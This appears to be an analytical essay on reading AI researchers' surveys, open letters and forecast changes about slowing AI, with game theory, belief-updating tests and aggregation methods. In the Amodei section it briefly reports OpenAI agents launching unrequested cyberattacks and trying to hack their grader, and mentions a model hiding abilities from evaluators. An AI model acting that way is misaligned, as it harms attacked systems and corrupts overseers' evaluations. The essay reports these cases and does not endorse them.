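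AI Impacts criticises the London survey for leaving out about 20 percent of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 of 5,318 questionnaires, and say they kept only those that were complete and had a ticked consent box. It is hard to see why that would favour either side of the debate about slowing AI. The low response rate is a bigger concern, because people with strong feelings about the pace of AI had more reason to reply.

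The newest figure comes from a November 2026 press report, in which Sandle reported a majority for "slowing or stopping" frontier AI. Readers cannot draw any conclusion from it without knowing the survey's sample, wording and answer options.

### What a signature shows

Signatures are harder to interpret than survey answers, because people can only sign the whole text or not sign it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Some people may have signed it without expecting a catastrophe or thinking that six months would help prevent one.

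For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories and found that their reasons for signing varied widely. Many did not expect the pause to happen, or thought it would achieve little. Relatively few were mainly afraid that AI would destroy humanity, and a good number were more concerned about how fast companies were competing.

A researcher can consistently sign a call for a pause that they expect to achieve nothing. Signing a letter is much easier than stopping research, and it can draw attention to a problem even if no laboratory complies. The signatories had decided that the letter was worth publishing, but not necessarily that the pause was worth having.

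The 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks. CBS News headlined its report as a call for a slowdown, but the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down.

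Some signatories do say in their personal comments that they want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", but also that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, was more guarded. He signed to help establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and hoped that companies would start designing them before the government became involved. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, with "immense benefit and immense risk", and thought the world should take its time. All three signed the same statement, but Gao has a definite policy in mind, Schulman wants mechanisms ready in case they are needed, and Yager comes close to a textbook statement of ambivalence.

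The comments don't show how common each of these views is. Only 76 people's comments accompany the statement, about 6 percent of the number who signed, and people who comment probably care more than most.

The 1,171 signatures are good evidence that many people who build advanced AI, including some of the most senior, want the option of slowing it. They are not evidence that most of their colleagues do, and they can't be converted into a percentage of AI researchers. Employees who did not sign may have opposed the request, missed it, or agreed with it but worried about their jobs. Pressure could also have led some employees to sign, since the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and an employee takes little risk by signing what the boss has signed.

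### Support that depends on rivals

Gao's two remarks are consistent if his support for a slowdown is conditional on others joining in. This is a coordination problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company, and higher is better.

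| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A continues | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both companies prefer a joint slowdown to any other outcome. But a company that slows down alone gets nothing, so each company's decision depends on how much it trusts the other to slow down too. Let q be the probability A assigns to B slowing down. If A slows down, its expected payoff is 4q. If A continues, its expected payoff is 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Slowing down is better for A when 4q is greater than 2 + q, which is when q is above two-thirds.

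If two AI companies would both rather slow down together, but each thinks the other is 50 percent likely to slow down, both will continue. Their researchers might then say no when asked whether their own company should slow down, but yes when asked whether both companies should.

This is why Schulman's "common knowledge" matters. It means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A public statement signed by senior people from both companies could raise q from 50 to 70 percent without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

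In a conditional pledge, each company promises to slow down if its rival makes the same promise. In the example, signing is safe because a company that signs alone doesn't have to slow down. Once both have signed, neither gains by breaking its promise, since it would get 3 instead of 4.

The pledge fails if continuing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Each company would then do better to continue whatever its rival does, so each would be tempted to sign and cheat. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and solving it takes inspections and penalties as well as promises. Which situation the companies are in depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. An executive who believes that racing ahead alone would probably end in catastrophe will value it at less than 4, while one who expects to win the market safely will value it at more.

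A pledge to slow down is more fragile when it involves more companies, because one refusal can lead all the others to drop out. Suppose there are five companies. Two will slow down if at least one other does, and the remaining three require at least two, three and four others respectively. If all five sign, every company's condition is met. But if one of the two least demanding companies refuses, the company that needed four others drops out, which leaves three. The company that needed three others then drops out, followed by the one that needed two. The last company has no others to join, so it doesn't slow down either.

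A questionnaire about an "international slowdown" would miss this, because researchers at all five companies might tick "support". It would help to ask, "Which companies and countries would have to take part?" and "What would you do if one refused?" Getting enough of them to agree may be very difficult. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites one expert who thinks it could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

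### A shared worry and a split over rules

Researchers who share a fear may still disagree about what to do, even when they have time to explain themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

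The interviews were about AI that does AI research, with each generation of systems helping to build a better one. According to the abstract, 20 of the 25 interviewees (80 percent) saw this as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a chart in the same paper as showing that 14 (56 percent) ranked it as a serious or primary risk. Field and colleagues used an AI model to sort the interviews into the chart categories, while Field alone identified the themes, and nobody measured whether a second person would have classified the answers the same way. Worry was evidently common, but the difference between the two figures is large enough to matter in a headline.

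Participants mainly feared that automated research would make other AI dangers worse (18 interviews) and that progress would become too fast for people to understand or control (17 interviews).

They were divided on "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments if AI crosses them. A halt is one such response. Their objections were mostly about whether a rule could work:

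- A precise limit, such as a score on a test, is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger. A vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is closer to the danger but hard to measure.
- A researcher at a leading company said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that everyone was obeying.
- A former employee of one thought that a limit set too early would hold back useful work, and that one set too late would be useless.

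Another company researcher thought AI might cross a limit without anything terrible happening, and then a ban would have done needless harm. A person could hold any of these objections and still think the risk is high. If people with these objections took the society's survey, they may well have answered no to a halt.

According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency. Five clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often before being asked about it. Their suggestions included compulsory reports on how much AI research companies have automated. Reporting alone wouldn't slow anything down, but rivals need such information to make promises that depend on each other's behaviour. They may not get it otherwise. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves.

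Field and colleagues also found that the workplace affected what people felt able to say. Researchers at the leading companies said they regularly discussed self-improving AI, with their managers' encouragement. One PhD student said that anyone who raises the subject in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". So an academic who says nothing about a slowdown may be protecting their reputation, while a company researcher who voices concern may partly be repeating management's views. Some participants pointed out that people who already believe in very powerful AI are more likely to join the leading companies.

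### Comparing the answers

The results differ in at least three ways at once.

| Source and population | Date | What people responded to | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter: signatories | March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Signed, often without expecting a pause |
| O’Donovan and colleagues: 4,260 authors of AI papers, mostly in universities or research organisations | June–July 2024 | "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" | 29% for, about 40% against, about 30% neither |
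| AAAI: up to 475 people, mostly academics | Published March 2025 | Halting AGI research until people can fully control it | 70% opposed, possibly including people who thought a halt unenforceable |
| AAAI: the same survey | Published March 2025 | An acceptable balance of risk and benefit, or direct pursuit of AGI, as the priority | 77% and 23% |
| Field and colleagues: 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits | August–September 2025 | Interview questions on automated AI research and red lines | 20 (or 14) saw a serious risk; split on red lines |
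| *Pacing the Frontier*: 1,171 AI company employees | July 2026 | Government support for tools to slow AI development | Signed |

The society's 77 percent and 70 percent figures come from the same survey, so the difference between them is due to the questions. Wording is also the most likely reason the society's respondents seem more enthusiastic about AI research than the London ones, since both samples were mostly academic and the surveys were less than a year apart. A person who wants AI to continue at a moderate pace would both oppose the halt and reject top speed.

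The interviews provide the best evidence that views differ between populations, because everyone discussed the same topics in the same two months. Company researchers tended to see a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. This is suggestive at most, since one group had seven people and the other nine. It would also be wrong to generalise from the leading AI companies to industry as a whole. In the London survey, researchers in firms were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

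These results cannot show that opinion changed over time, because nobody asked the same population the same question twice. Any of three changes could explain researchers' apparent shift from opposing a halt in 2025 to supporting restraint in 2026. The sample changed from mostly academics to company employees, and the proposal changed from a halt to a set of tools. AI also advanced in between. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, commenting on the July statement, described systems that performed "superhuman feats of software engineering" and made breakthroughs in mathematics.

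A fairly cheap experiment could separate the effects of wording, population and time. Researchers could survey random samples of academics and of employees at the leading companies, asking half of each group about a halt until AI can be fully controlled and the other half about developing tools for a slowdown. Comparing the halves would show the effect of wording, and comparing academics with employees would show the effect of population. Repeating the same survey a year later would show whether opinions had changed.

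## Reading a change of mind

Suppose an AI researcher opposed a halt in 2024 and supports one in 2026. She was asked the same question both times, and she says she has changed her mind. A minister might give her view more weight than that of someone who always wanted a halt, because a reversal looks like a response to evidence. But people also reverse their stated positions when they change jobs, or when they can finally say what they thought all along.

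### Five explanations and how to test them

| What changed | Test |
|---|---|
| The evidence | Did the expert say beforehand that a result like this would change their view? |
| The arguments | Can they state the new argument and say which part of their old reasoning was wrong? |
| The situation | Do they still think their old answer was right at the time? |
| Their incentives | Did the new view come before or after the new job, funder or investment? |
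| Their freedom to speak | Did they already say the same thing in private? |

The test for new evidence is the most demanding, because people can cite almost any news as the reason for a change of mind after the fact. Suppose a virologist says in January that she would oppose the bird-flu work if anyone caught a virus in a top-security laboratory. In June somebody does, and she comes out against the work. Her explanation is much easier to believe than that of a colleague who cites the same accident but hadn't said beforehand that one would change his mind. The prediction has to be specific, because a statement like "I would stop if it became too dangerous" fits any outcome.

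When an expert credits a new argument for a change of mind, an analyst can check whether the expert can explain it to others and whether it also persuades people whose careers haven't changed. The expert couldn't have said in advance which new argument would persuade them, since anyone who could describe the argument would already have it.

An expert's two answers can both be correct if the situation changed between them. A researcher whose view of the danger hasn't changed may have opposed a halt in 2024 because nobody could detect a hidden data centre, and may support one now because inspectors can.

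Incentives and freedom to speak are easy to confuse because both tend to change when someone leaves an employer. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. He also said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. So he had changed his mind and also become freer to say so. An interviewer could separate the two by asking when he changed his mind and whom he told.

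### Bombs, genes and mirror bacteria

In October 1949, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised the US government against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee doubted that the existing design would work. Oppenheimer and five colleagues also signed a statement saying that such a bomb might become a weapon of genocide and "should never be produced". In 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and Oppenheimer stopped opposing the work. At his 1954 security clearance hearing, he said that the 1949 programme had made little technical sense, but that the new one was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it on those grounds.

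The new design answered Oppenheimer's technical objection but hardly answered the moral one, since a workable bomb was more dangerous. It also didn't meet the condition the signatories had named in 1949, when they thought the world better off without a demonstration of the weapon until the climate of world opinion changed. The situation had also changed, because President Truman had ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950 and the United States was at war in Korea by that summer. Oppenheimer gave his explanation three years later, to a board that was deciding whether to trust him. His reversal was only partial, since a government panel he chaired still argued in 1952 for postponing the first test.

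Some of the scientists who paused genetic engineering also came to regret their restraint. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other biologists published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because bacteria with new genes might spread disease. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the letter but spoke against restrictions at Asilomar. He later called the whole episode needless, saying that nobody had any evidence of danger.

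Nobody had evidence of danger when Watson signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause, either. The letter said that its concern rested on potential rather than demonstrated risk. The lack of evidence therefore can't explain his change of mind unless he had also changed his view of how much evidence a pause requires. Scientists who became less worried later in the decade had better grounds. By 1979, for example, researchers had put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that it infected mice far less readily than the virus itself did. But a harmless outcome doesn't prove that the pause was a mistake, because in 1974 nobody could have known how the experiments would turn out.

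Some biologists who had worked towards making mirror life turned against it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was one of the biologists who changed their minds. In December 2024, she and 37 other scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the handedness of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence. The viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably couldn't attack mirror ones.

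The reversal came from an argument that took shape when people who build cells compared notes with immunologists and ecologists. No experiment had gone wrong, since a mirror bacterium was still at least a decade away. This change of mind does well on the tests. The group published a long technical report that others could check, and some of its members were giving up a project of their own. They also said they would reconsider if there were compelling evidence that mirror organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. However, giving up a distant goal is easier than giving up a working laboratory, and the group still supported research on mirror molecules, which can't reproduce.

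### How much should a forecast move?

When an expert gives probabilities, a reader can test their changes of mind without relying on their explanation. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who learn something should, on average, become surer. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming surer is probably reacting to noise.

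Augenblick and Rabin measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability of an event. This is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50 percent, and zero when p is 0 or 100 percent. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

They illustrate this with two coin tosses and the probability that both will be heads. It starts at 25 percent, so uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, which is a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100 percent, which is a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the uncertainty the tosses removed.

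The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single change from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p − q)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational forecaster's present estimate, p, equals the average of the estimates, q, that they expect to hold later, so p − q is zero on average. Since the forecaster already knows p, the whole expression is also zero on average.

An AI researcher might put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent, then 30, then 10 again, then 40. The squared changes add up to a movement of 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.17. The researcher is also less sure than at the start, as uncertainty has risen by 0.15, from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Movement therefore exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.17 + 0.15 = 0.32, when on average the difference should be zero.

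This looks bad, but a single path proves nothing, because the rule is about averages and a rational person can receive confusing news. Depending on the news, a rational forecaster could follow exactly this path up to about 6.5 percent of the time. (The three changes have probabilities of at most 1/3, 7/9 and 1/4, which multiply to 0.065.) The path is also well within Augenblick and Rabin's simplest limit for a single path, which gives a rational forecaster who starts at 10 percent at most a 5 percent chance of a total movement above 0.09/0.05 = 1.8, more than ten times the movement here.

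With many paths, chance differences should average out. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the average only when the forecasts' total movement is at least 3, which would take about 18 paths like this one. If movement then exceeded the fall in uncertainty, the forecasters would probably be overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew before. If it fell short, they would probably be underreacting or clinging to their first opinion. In forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, movement was 20 percent too high. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others.

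Large random errors also add movement. An ambivalent researcher who says 10 or 30 percent depending on which considerations come to mind adds 0.04 with every switch, despite learning nothing new. A high score could therefore reflect either overreaction or an unsettled opinion, and in both cases a minister should be wary of acting on the latest figure.

A forecast that keeps moving in the same direction is also a warning sign. If it goes from 10 percent to 15, 20, 25 and 30, the earlier steps were probably too small. A short run can still be luck, because if rises and falls are equally likely, three changes in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong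 evidence. An expert might therefore change a forecast too much after a striking anecdote and too little after a major result.

### AI forecasts that moved

The movement test needs probabilities of a definite event, but many of the best-known AI forecasts are dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that we can't judge a sequence of expected values suspicious without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. A 13-year shift is very large if the forecaster's margin of error was five years, but modest if it was fifty.

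The forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The 2023 survey covered more conferences and reached mostly different people, so the shift doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, although the release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys makes new evidence the obvious explanation.

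The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is better for this purpose because it asked the same people the same question twice, nine months apart. The question was how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8 and agriculture is at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. About 74 percent of individuals stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15 percent went up by more than that and 11 percent went down by more than that. The experts' average therefore rose even though many of them had not become more impressed by AI.

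The same panel may still have been underreacting in the spring of 2026. The experts forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours. This one result is weak evidence, but earlier forecasts of AI progress had also been too low.

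The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts more dramatically. Its members are known for the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research during that year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at only about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Two months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts again, slightly, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

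The large change came on 10 November, just after METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

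Three changes in the same direction might suggest that the first two were too small. But the third also had a definite cause, and the group had left a record of how surprising it was. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive model had given a speed-up of this size by November less than a 4 percent chance. Evidence like that should move people a long way. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent confident in a slow model, which gives the result a 4 percent chance, and 10 percent confident in a fast one, which gives it a 40 percent chance. After seeing the result, the forecaster's confidence in the fast model should be

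(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 53 percent

The size of the change is therefore not a sign of irrationality. The greater weakness is that so much of it depends on one report about one company. Lifland and colleagues say METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

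*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other forecasters reconsidering their dates after the same METR report. A minister who hears five of them announce shorter timelines in one week is mostly hearing five reactions to that one report.

### Asking in advance what would change a forecast

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot that asked ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting how particular results would affect their forecasts. The main question was how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would contain as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The pilot measured progress by how much more computing power older methods would have needed to match the newer models.

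The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. Participants then estimated the probability again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5 percent, while the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent. Most of the disagreement on this question was therefore about whether AI would become that capable.

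Both groups thought they would learn little from a much easier test, on research tasks lasting about a day. Many participants already expected AI to pass it by 2027, and a result people expect can't change their minds much. A government that wants to settle a disagreement should commission tests that both sides would find informative, and this kind of questionnaire is a cheap way to identify them.

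No result in the pilot settled the disagreement about harm. Participants estimated the chances of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5 percent and the experts' were above 18 percent. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but a wide gap remained. If that acceleration happens and the two groups still disagree about the danger, each will be consistent with its earlier estimates.

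We can also use the same averaging rule to check whether advance answers are consistent. A superforecaster who says 8 percent now and 18 percent if AI succeeds at the month-long projects can't consistently think success is more than about 44 percent likely, because 44 percent of 18 is about 8. If she says success is 70 percent likely, she should revise one of her numbers immediately.

With so few participants, the medians are weak evidence of what AI experts in general think, and METR found signs that people had understood the threefold speed-up differently. The answers are more useful as a record of 18 individual commitments. METR and the institute could go back to the same people after each major result and compare their reactions with what they said they would do. A participant who doesn't change their mind when the named result arrives may have a good reason, but would at least have to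 explain it.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Amodei says he called for slowing AI down in September 2026 mainly because the situation had changed, although the call looks like a reversal of his 2023 view. He still defends that earlier view, writing that using extra time to study the dangers of the 2023 models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei also cites two pieces of new evidence. One is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. METR's later estimate supports the first point, at least for Anthropic. His account would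 be even more convincing if it included a statement from 2023 that he would favour a slowdown once models could deceive people or attack computers.

Amodei's position on a general pause has not changed. He wrote in November that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he added. He named this condition in advance, but an outsider could not check whether it had been met. Outsiders could much more easily hold him to a statement such as "we would stop if outside evaluators found that a model had hidden its abilities from us."

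Critics suspect that incentives have changed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei means what he says, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that require every company to do the testing Anthropic already does would cost its rivals more than Anthropic. Karpf also thinks that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since "he is not worried enough to delay going public". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports a related objection from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who told the companies to slow down and ask for nothing in return.

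Amodei gave his fullest reply in October, to a different critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), one was to withhold its Mythos-class models from general release from February until June while it strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thought this had probably given up much of a several-month lead. He also said that rivals use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it, and conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

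In November he announced another sacrifice, a six-week delay in training, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland estimates that this would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continued. He estimates that a separate 14-day wait before Anthropic uses new models for AI research would do more, delaying one milestone by about two weeks and another by about four if the company kept it up. The gestures can still be sincere, since a delay can be expensive for a company and achieve little. But the small effects suggest that the risk would not fall much if Anthropic slowed down alone, as Sacks advised.

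Self-interest also fails to explain who agreed with Amodei. If slowing down mainly protected the leader, its rivals should have objected. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did, but ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea. Karpf describes OpenAI as losing to Anthropic. Altman's support could still be self-interested if strict rules would protect all the large companies from smaller ones. Amodei may also have faced internal pressure, since Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) notes that the September essay appeared days after an employee resigned over safety.

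The sacrifices Amodei lists are decent evidence that he is sincere, which Karpf already accepts. They are weaker evidence that his proposals are right, because a sincere executive can still find it easiest to believe in rules that suit his company. If Anthropic fell behind, Amodei's position would help show whether he is moved by the evidence he cites or by his company's interests. If the evidence moves him, he should want binding limits just as much, even if they kept Anthropic from catching up.

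## Combining the answers of ambivalent experts

Even a minister who knows what each expert means, and which changes of mind to take seriously, will often want one answer from the whole group. The experts can talk until they agree on one, or an analyst can calculate one from their separate answers. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) lists objectivity among the advantages of using a formula. Two analysts who apply the same formula to the same answers will get the same result, but someone has to choose the formula, and that choice can affect the result more than any one expert's answer does.

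### Three summaries of the same five answers

Suppose five AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent. Besides the mean and the median, forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 10 percent is odds of 1/9 and 50 percent is odds of 1. The analyst multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root, which is 0.036, and divides that by 1.036 to get a probability of about 3.5 percent. The last two columns show what happens if one researcher gives a more extreme answer.

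| Summary | Result | If the lowest answer were 0.0001% | If the highest answer were 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.3% |

The mean is the right summary if one of the five experts has a sound estimate, the others have nothing to add, and the minister can't tell which expert that is. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean for this reason and because it keeps related probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50 percent and the other two 25 percent. The mean gives each event a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5 percent, so the total is about 97 percent instead of 100.

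One reader replied with the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a great bargain. One badly mistaken person can keep the mean high, however good the evidence against their estimate is.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who give extreme answers only when they have good evidence. Another reader imagined experts who watch the same events unfold but stop watching at different times. Those who watched longest usually give the most extreme forecasts, and this formula gives their forecasts more weight. It also handles new evidence more consistently. If the five researchers learn something that doubles everyone's odds, the geometric mean of odds comes to 6.7 percent whether the analyst combines the answers before or after they update. The mean comes to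 23.4 percent if the analyst combines the answers first and 19.3 percent if the researchers update first.

On ordinary forecasting questions, the geometric mean of odds is slightly more accurate than the mean or the median. Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that it beat both on 69 geopolitical questions answered by 1,300 forecasters. On 847 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. But those forecasters could learn from their mistakes, while a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million has had no such practice and may only be copying the smallest number on the form. The geometric mean of odds also falls to zero if one person answers zero, whatever everyone else answers.

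The median is defensible when the analyst distrusts extreme answers in both directions, or only wants to describe a typical expert. But it ignores how far the other answers are from it.

None of the three is right if the experts have independent evidence. If two experts start at 50 percent and each finds separate evidence that lowers their estimate to 25, the combined evidence justifies an estimate of 10 percent. If they had started at 10 percent and risen to 25, it would justify 50. An analyst therefore needs to ask where each expert started and what they have read. AI researchers mostly read the same arguments, so counting their opinions as separate evidence would usually be a mistake.

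### The gap in the AI Impacts survey

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers gave a median chance of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. The lower half of respondents all answered 5 percent or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean. The upper half contributed at least 13.7 points, so their answers averaged at least 27 percent. Grace and colleagues also report that the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points, so at least a quarter of respondents answered 19 percent or more.

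"The typical researcher says 5 percent" is therefore a fair description of the field. But a minister who thinks all respondents are equally likely to be right should use 16.2 percent, because the expected loss from a catastrophe is proportional to its probability. The choice between these figures could decide the policy. In the earlier example, a halt that removed a fifth of the risk was worthwhile only if the risk was above 10 percent.

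I would not put much weight on the mean of 16.2 percent either, since it depends on the answers that are hardest to interpret. If a tenth of respondents had written 50 to mean "no idea", their answers would account for 5 of the 16.2 points, and the mean without them would be 12.4 percent.

The choice of summary also affects whether opinion seems to have changed. On the survey's question about the long-run effects of very capable AI, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, while the median stayed the same. The share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, a real change that the median did not reflect.

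Respondents can disagree widely even when the mean and median of their answers are close. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked a self-selected audience at Harvard an adapted version of the extinction question. The mean was 50.5 percent and the median was between 40 and 60 percent. Those figures could result from nearly everyone answering about 50 percent, or from answers spread evenly from 0 to 100.

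### When one expert gives two answers

Suppose an AI researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent at the start of an interview, and at 20 percent after the interviewer asks her to argue against herself. The obvious way to combine her answers is to average them, and some evidence suggests that this helps.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events. About half of the students then simply answered again. The others looked at their first estimates, assumed they were wrong, thought of reasons why, and gave new estimates. Averaging the two estimates reduced error by 4.1 percent for these students, compared with their first estimate alone, but by only 0.3 percent for those who just answered again. Averaging with another student's estimate would have reduced error by 7.1 percent, so arguing with oneself gave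 a bit more than half the benefit of a second person's estimate. Of the 50 students who argued with themselves, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate.

Averaging helps when the errors fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the right answer is 100 and someone guesses 110 and then 80, the average is 95, which is closer than either guess. Students who argued with themselves gave guesses on both sides of the true date 13.6 percent of the time, compared with 7.9 percent for those who only repeated the task.

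White and Antonakis challenged the extra gain from arguing with oneself. They pointed out that students who just answered again gave the same date 20 percent of the time, while those who argued with themselves did so only 1 percent of the time. The advantage of arguing disappeared under a measure of accuracy that removed this difference. Herzog and Hertwig's reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), defended their measure but accepted that the result depends on it. Both sides agree that averaging two of one's own estimates helps.

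The gain may not carry over to catastrophes. Two guesses at a date can fall on either side of the right answer, but two probabilities of a catastrophe can't, because it either happens (100 percent) or doesn't (0 percent). Averaging still reduces the expected squared error compared with picking one of the answers at random. But if no catastrophe happens, the researcher's 2 percent will have been closer than the average of 11 percent, and if one does, her 20 percent will have been closer.

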